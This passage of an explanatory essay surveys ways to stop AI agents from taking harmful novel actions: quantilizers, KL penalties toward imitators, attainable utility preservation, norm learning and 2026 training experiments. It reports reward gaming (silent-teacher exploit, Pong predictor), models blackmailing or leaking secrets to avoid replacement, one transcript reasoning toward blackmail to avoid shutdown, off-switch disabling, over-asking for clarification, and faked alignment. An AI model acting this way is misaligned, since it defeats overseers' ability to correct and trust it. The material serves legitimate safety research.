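The bound applies to any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of, which is an advantage over a blacklist. But it is only useful if people rarely cause the harm themselves. When millions of people used CFC spray cans, the cost of human behaviour was already high, and a limit of a hundred times that cost would have protected nobody.

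Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why no other strategy offers a better guarantee. If an agent takes some action much more often than people do, that action might be the one that causes the hidden harm. An agent that maximises a mixture of reward and similarity to human behaviour has the same problem, because it also tends to settle on a single action.

Quantilizing can also remove benefits that the score leaves out. If one courier in ten stops to hold a door for patients and the robot's goal counts only minutes, those slower trips drop out of the top-scoring fraction. One of Carey's conditions for using a quantilizer is that it must not reduce the frequency of very large benefits that the goal omits.

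*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to an agent whose reward readings are wrong in a few states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random among those with a reading above a threshold. If one state in 100 is corrupt, the best threshold is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's average loss is close to zero when corrupt states are rare. But a hospital could hardly let a robot visit every state first, because some states would endanger patients.

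### Twenty small choices

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the agent makes one choice after another. Suppose the robot passes 20 junctions. Couriers turn left or right equally often at each, and only someone who turns left every time ends up in the operating theatre. A courier ends up there about once in a million trips. If left scores slightly better at every junction, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always turns left and enters the theatre on every trip.

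Each choice can double the probability of harm, so over 20 choices the multiplier is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. With an average human cost of 0.001 per trip, the bound is about 1,049. If the worst possible cost is 1, this bound is uninformative because the cost could never exceed 1 anyway.

Applying q = 0.5 once to the whole trip would keep the multiplier at 2. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this for choosing a whole policy in a Markov decision process. But the best half of couriers' trips may be only slightly better than the average trip. To get a plan that only one person in a million would produce, a designer has to accept a multiplier of a million and may have to sample about a million human plans. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

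### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar plan

Every whitelist of actions people have taken has the problem that permitted steps can combine into something no person has done. Couriers sometimes put parcels down beside the fire door while they look for a signature. A robot could block the exit, which no courier has ever done, by stacking 40 parcels against that door using only steps that couriers take.

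The problem is worse on a computer, where a few kinds of step can be combined to produce almost anything. People have pressed every key on a keyboard, so a whitelist of keystrokes would include them all. With 50 keys, it would permit about 10³⁴ different lines of 20 characters, including commands that delete a hospital's records. On computers that run only approved software, attackers already exploit this by giving new instructions to an approved program, such as Microsoft's PowerShell, instead of installing their own.

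If the whitelist instead contains only complete plans that people have carried out, it excludes the blocked fire door and the deleted records. It also excludes nearly all useful work, because almost every email, program and delivery schedule is new as a whole. Even a courier's walk is new if its description includes the position of every footstep.

So "do only what people have done" becomes a rule only once the designer chooses how finely to describe actions and how many steps to group together. Describing actions by their effects, such as whether people can still leave by the fire door, would rule out the stacked parcels without banning new routes. But to choose that description, the designer has to know why the exit matters, which is knowledge of the rule's purpose rather than of what couriers did.

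### Reinforcement learning close to an imitator

Developers of language models use a softer form of this rule. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers while penalizing it for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which here measures how strongly the trained model's choices indicate that the original model didn't make them. If the original gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the trained model always takes it, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9.

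Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the best policy under this penalty:

new probability of x = (original probability of x) × exp(reward of x) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the reward term includes the weight of the penalty. An action with an original probability of 1 in 1,000 and a reward 10 points higher than every alternative ends up about 22 times as likely as all the alternatives together. If its original probability is exactly zero, it stays at zero whatever the reward. A perfect imitator of people who would never do something harmful would therefore be a firm safeguard.

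Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a learned imitator does not give this protection. An imitator has seen only some of what people do, so it can't assign zero probability to everything they would refuse to do. It might assign a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an outrageous action that people would never take. An agent that takes the action once in 10,000 times then matches the imitator perfectly and receives no penalty, even though its divergence from the real people is infinite.

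### Why novelty loosens the hold

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives more weight to shorter ones. Suppose it has watched the couriers for years. One hypothesis is that couriers take the path. Another is that they take the path until a drone arrives, and then do whatever earns the robot the most reward. Both predict the same behaviour until a drone arrives, so years of observation without a drone cannot change their relative probability, which depends on how many extra bits the second hypothesis takes to write down.

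If it takes 20 extra bits, it starts at about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary hypothesis. The robot can wait for a drone to arrive and then behave as the strange hypothesis predicts. It pays a penalty of about 14 for the switch, because 14 is roughly the logarithm of a million, and then acts freely at almost no further cost. The theorem states that for any target score v below the best achievable, some policy beats v with a total divergence of less than:

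constant × [ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) ]

K of something is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the agent's goal, E is the unprecedented event (the drone's arrival), and d is a small fixed amount of code for searching through plans. The last term is for the number v × ξ, where ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data does raise K(E), because the simplest event yet to happen becomes more complicated, but Cohen and colleagues prove that K(E) grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

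This is the same ambiguity that left the cost of flying undetermined for a constraint learner, and a softer whitelist does not remove it. But the result is about an imitator that no real computer could run, and it shows only that a bad policy exists within the budget. For that policy to cause harm, an actual agent would have to find it, and a high score would have to be harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume the second condition based on other work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

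### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in written conversations with a student. Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, played the student and was also the imitator. Another program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward.

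The agent had a fixed KL budget for each conversation. With 10 units, it could raise the probability of an event from 1 in 22,000 under Mixtral to 1. Other agents had a budget of 20 units.

The agents with a budget of 20 units learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. An agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used very little of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. The agents with 10 units sent empty replies less consistently.

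Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 consists of a teacher repeatedly ignoring remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained Mixtral teacher over the agents with a budget of 10 units in 85 per cent of cases, and over those with 20 units in 89 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-unit agents were silent even more of the time, because they had already used the budget needed to switch to silence.

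The evidence comes from six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. The agents' exploit, staying silent, was mundane rather than catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can stay close to an imitator by the standard measure and yet behave as hardly any person would.

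### An imitator that stops and asks

Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter imitator, which follows the rule "don't do anything I mightn't do" instead of "don't do anything I wouldn't do". It keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Cautious imitator |
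|---|---|---|---|
| Take the path | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Walk round the gardens | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fly the drone | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.3 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, so the imitator asks a person for help in the remaining 30 per cent of cases. If the hypotheses the imitator keeps include the true description of the demonstrator, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Staying close to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as staying close to the demonstrator, so the robot will not fly if a courier would never fly.

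As the imitator learns, its hypotheses agree more often and it asks less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum over all steps. This still allows many questions. An agent that asked with probability t^(−0.4) at step t would satisfy the theorem and ask about 6,600 questions in its first million steps.

Each question takes somebody's time. If the hospital's robot makes 200 trips a day, asks five questions per trip and waits 30 seconds for each answer, it needs more than eight hours of a supervisor's attention daily, and employing a courier might cost less. Some questions also arise when the robot cannot safely wait, for example when it is in the path of an ambulance.

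Nobody yet knows how well this would work, because the cautious imitator, like the ideal one, is impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses. If every model in the group makes the same mistake about couriers, their agreement will not protect against it.

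### Move 37

A famous move in the board game Go suggests what would be lost under these restrictions. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where experts would hardly ever have played. DeepMind's researchers reported that the part of AlphaGo trained on human games gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and commentators came to regard the move as brilliant.

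| Rule | Effect on move 37 |
|---|---|
| Play only moves that people have made in exactly this position | Almost certainly forbids it, because the position was new |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | Allows it at most one time in 100 |
| KL budget of 10 for the whole game | Allows it, but the move alone uses 9.2 |
| Place a stone on any empty point, as people do | Allows it, along with nearly every other legal move |

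A quantilizer would need a q of 1 in 10,000 to play the move every time, which would raise its bound on harm to 10,000 times the human level. The arithmetic is the same for a brilliant move and a disastrous one, because the distribution of human actions measures only how rare they are. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and expect their approach to allow performance somewhat better than human, but not the best a machine could achieve.

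Permitting only what people have done can sacrifice a lot of performance. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. But Go is unusually well suited to permitting every move, because a bad move can only lose a game and the rules define exactly who has won.

Asking for approval might not have got move 37 played either, because some expert commentators at first took it for a mistake. A cautious overseer would have refused it, and one who trusted AlphaGo enough to approve a move that looked wrong would have had no way to catch a move that really was wrong. In Go, the result of the game showed within hours whether the move was a mistake. If an agent had asked in 1950 whether it could release CFCs, the best chemists would have told it to go ahead, and more than 20 years would have passed before anyone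 had grounds to correct them.

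## Learning the reason for a prohibition instead of the forbidden act

In 1950, a rule against damaging the ozone layer would have covered CFCs, although nobody yet knew that they damaged it. An agent that followed this rule and worked out the chemistry would have stopped releasing them without waiting for a treaty.

Learning the reason for a prohibition is the best reply to the argument that learned prohibitions must fail on new actions. People can refrain only from what they are able to do, but they can care about an outcome long before anyone knows all the ways to cause it. If the kitchen robot learns not to burn the child, its rule covers the pan, the jug and the magnet. The robot still has to learn the right rule and recognise which actions would break it.

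### Penalising large effects

Some methods avoid learning what people value by penalising the agent for changing its environment too much, on the assumption that serious harm usually involves a large change. Such a penalty is called an impact measure.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduce an impact measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent never has to pursue these goals, and they need not be things that anybody wants. For each one, it estimates how well it could achieve the goal after taking an action, and how well it could achieve it after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

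penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing keeps the penalty on a similar scale whatever units the auxiliary goals use.

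Suppose the hospital's delivery robot gets an arm strong enough to push a locked glass door off its hinges. Going through the doorway is quicker than going round, but no human courier could have broken the door this way. The table treats each option as a single action and uses three auxiliary goals.

| | Do nothing | Break the door | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q for locking the pharmacy | 10 | 0 | 10 |
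| Q for reaching the laundry | 10 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Q for recharging | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Penalty | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total with λ = 0.67 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The penalty makes the robot go round instead of breaking the door, which would otherwise score higher (1 against 0.9). This works without anyone showing the robot a broken door or writing a rule about doors.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it would also discourage the robot from copying the hospital's master key, since a copy would help with almost any goal. Turner and his co-authors included gains so that the penalty would discourage the robot from preventing its own shutdown. If people are about to switch the robot off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve anything. Preventing the shutdown then improves its prospects for every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would permit it.

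Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. The side effects to avoid included getting a crate stuck in a corner, bumping into a person and disabling the off-switch. An ordinary agent failed three of the five tests, while a version of AUP that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world passed them all. Even five random goals were enough to make an agent careful. They attribute this to a correlation between goals. An agent that stays able to pursue some goals usually stays able to pursue others, including the one its designers should have given it.

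A simpler version without a model failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch, so if it did nothing at first, it could still disable the switch at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.996, a goal of staying switched on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits a step. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with being off would give 250. The planning version avoids this by working out what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing. It would have to look decades ahead to catch the harm from CFCs in the same way.

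AUP also misses harms that don't affect the auxiliary goals. If the delivery robot's description of the world leaves out what other companies know, sending them photographs of patients' names changes none of its Q-values and so incurs no penalty. Nor does AUP penalise harm from doing nothing, so a robot that stands still in the path of an ambulance has a penalty of zero.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also points out that designers have to compute a Q-function for every auxiliary goal, have no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, and get no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm. If λ is too large, the agent becomes useless. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the run and left it unable to pursue the auxiliary goals.

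### Filling the gaps from shared norms

People sometimes want a large effect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who compared a robot's reward to an employment contract, imagine a worker carrying boxes who can't meet a deadline without knocking over a vase. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. A rule to minimise impact doesn't account for these differences.

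Contracts also do not cover such cases. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Drafting more terms costs money, and a court may be unable to verify some facts. Economists call such contracts incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in a robot's reward for similar reasons.

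Human workers have courts and custom to fill such gaps, and a machine would need something in their place. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it would have to predict which actions its community would judge wrongful, and count those judgments as a cost. One simple way to write this is:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − w × P(the community would condemn a in s)

The weight w replaces the consequences that a human worker might face for breaking the vase, such as paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Courts and employers can't easily impose such penalties on a robot, but designers could imitate shame by making the robot lose reward whenever it predicts condemnation. When people can't tell how others will judge an act, they can consult lawyers or go to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots would need special institutions for this.

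This proposal avoids the main weakness of learning from behaviour, because people can judge actions they could not perform. The hospital's staff could quickly say whether they would object to a drone near the helipad. A learner trained on such judgments would have evidence about actions nobody had taken. The judgments would still depend on what people knew. Nobody would have condemned spray cans in 1950, because nobody knew then that CFC propellants damage the ozone layer.

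Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a machine that can infer the norms of whatever community it works in, instead of one whose designers program in a fixed set. They think programming in such a set is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Their proposal is a conjecture and a research programme, and they don't test it with an experiment.

They also draw a more immediate lesson from the economics of contracts, which is that strong incentives for easily measured results can harm results that are harder to measure. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a hospital that can measure its robot's delivery times well but patients' rest only roughly might give the robot less reward for each minute saved. This helps only if the reward includes some penalty for disturbing patients,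 because a robot that maximises its reward would otherwise still cross the ward to save a second.

### Same examples, different reasons

Language models already have some of the knowledge that such a machine would need, because the text they are trained on includes people's explanations of why they approve or disapprove of real and imagined actions. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether teaching a model such reasons affects how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

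In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) began with a deliberately trivial case. They wrote two documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one, the reason was affordability, and in the other it was a liking for American culture. They generated many articles discussing each document and trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, on each set. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

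The two copies generalised differently. The first preferred more affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the articles but not on the cheese conversations generalised less well. The experiment shows that the same behaviour can teach a model different values depending on the reasons it has read, but not that this works for prohibitions.

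Li, Wichers and colleagues then used a more serious test. An AI agent handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The training conversations were short and involved no email or other tools. The table gives the share of tests in which two versions of the Qwen model took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
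|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Good examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Articles explaining the principles, plus good examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the articles nor the examples did nearly as well alone. However, the advantage of the articles may shrink with more data. When the researchers used as many as 80,000 examples, those with reasoning worked about as well on Qwen3 as the combination did. Both rates were then close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish the two methods.

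In another of their experiments, all the models learned the same five rules. One group also learned the reasons for them, and another learned many detailed subrules of about the same total length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, which counts against the view that only reasons generalise.

Explanations did more than subrules to prevent one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5's rate of this failure was 20 per cent with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

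### Restraint with and without an explanation

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on examples of restraint with training on examples that also explained the restraint. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. First they trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI passed up a similar opportunity. This reduced the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent.

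The researchers then generated new transcripts with added instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The AI in these transcripts showed the same restraint but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

These transcripts closely resembled the test, so the model might have learned little beyond how to pass it. The researchers therefore trained it on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of the explained examples, and did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate of harmful behaviour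 rose to 19 per cent.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

This is strong evidence that training on examples of restraint alone can work poorly, even when the new situations look much like the old ones. It is weaker evidence that the reasons caused the improvement, because the added instructions and the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

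At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) got broad improvements in a different way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. It did better than a model with the usual training on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, 30 of them by a statistically significant margin, and significantly worse on three.

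When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best.

So a developer can get wide generalisation by rewarding good behaviour, without first training the model on documents that explain it. But the training still included principles, because each conversation came with written criteria for a good answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not compare their method with the same training plus explanations.

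All of these experiments tested models in new situations rather than with new abilities. People have always been able to blackmail and sabotage, and they have written a great deal about why both are wrong. None of the experiments let a model choose a harmful action that was impossible for humans and absent from existing text, so the results are only indirect evidence about the drone or the magnet.

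### Knowing a principle and misusing it

A model can recall a principle without acting on it. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing the traits they wanted it to have. Early versions of the model recalled the traits better than before but did not reliably show them in conversation. In later versions, training on the documents improved results on most of the safety tests, but not all. Training on example conversations improved results on every test, at least mildly.

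The same researchers also wanted a model to ask for clarification when a question was vague, so they trained it on conversations in which it reasonably did so. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" The document that worked best also explained when not to follow a trait and how to weigh one trait against another, though the researchers did not test separately whether these explanations made it work better.

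Models can also understand a norm but give it too little weight. In one transcript from Kutasov and colleagues, a model with the goal of serving American interests considers using a man's affair to stop him from shutting it down. It notes that this could count as blackmail, but decides to go ahead because it couldn't pursue its goal if it were shut down. After training on the advice conversations, a model in the same situation rejects blackmail and accepts the shutdown.

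*Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that language models often fail to follow principles they have stated. It distinguishes two ways to close the gap: training a model's explanations to match its behaviour, or training its behaviour to match its principles. The first makes the model's reports more honest but doesn't change its behaviour, so for a prohibition, only the second prevents harm.

### Two reasons to keep off the flower bed

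Even a learner that looks for reasons may find more than one that fits. Suppose the hospital's flower bed lies under the windows of a ground-floor ward. The hospital might ban couriers from the bed to protect the flowers or to protect the patients' privacy. Crossing the bed tramples the flowers and gives a view into the ward, while keeping to the path does neither.

| Action | If the reason is the flowers | If the reason is privacy |
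|---|---|---|
| Courier takes the path | Allowed | Allowed |
| Courier crosses the bed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Drone with a camera flies low over the bed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Robot without a camera drives across the bed | Forbidden | Allowed |

As with the two rule books for the drone, watching the couriers cannot show which reason is right. This limit is logical, so it applies even to a learner that understands flowers and privacy perfectly. The cheese experiment shows the same ambiguity in trained models.

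The hospital might settle the question in one sentence, which is a large advantage of learning from language. But people may have more than one reason and forget to state them all. A cautious robot could obey every reason that fits. This would rule out only a few harmless actions if there were two such reasons, but with fifty it might rule out nearly everything new, much as a whitelist does.

A more worrying alternative explanation is that the model behaves well only because it is in training. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining* suggests that a model that already knows what it is might conclude that its developers want to see certain traits, and that it had "better play along for now". Such a model could behave the same way in training as one that had adopted the principles.

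A reply under the post explains that the method normally teaches the principles before the model learns which AI it is. The email tests were an exception because they used models that had already learned this. Nobody has shown that the models in these experiments were only pretending to accept the principles, but good test results would not rule it out.

### Contested cases and searches for mistakes

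The right reason does not always settle a new case. The judges who disagreed about wiretaps in 1928 were all interpreting the same amendment. If half of a community would condemn an action and half would approve of it, a machine that predicts their judgments perfectly will put the probability of condemnation at 0.5. The designers then have to decide what the machine should do at 0.5, and so whose view prevails. In the language-model experiments, the developers chose the principles and measured whether models followed them, so the results don't show how such a model would handle a question on which people are divided.

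An agent that searches hard for a high score may also find the cases where its learned concept is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot has learned from years of quiet nights that an undisturbed patient lies still with closed eyes. If it gains access to the drug cabinet, it can meet this standard by sedating the patients, then drive through the ward any number of times. The concept worked well until the robot could make patients look as if they were resting when they were not.

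Turner and colleagues cite an agent that learned to play Pong using a reward predictor, which was a learned measure of what people wanted. The agent exploited a flaw in the predictor by hitting the ball back and forth indefinitely, much as other agents have found ways round explicit blocks.

For language models trained on reasons, the danger is still mostly theoretical. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but this further training rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. By contrast, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. It kept more of its good behaviour on other tests than the comparison model did.

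*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would train a language model to respect a rule and test it in situations its training didn't cover. They would then train it further in a way that makes violations more likely, and measure how long it takes to first break the rule and how many exposures it takes to reverse its disposition to follow the rule.
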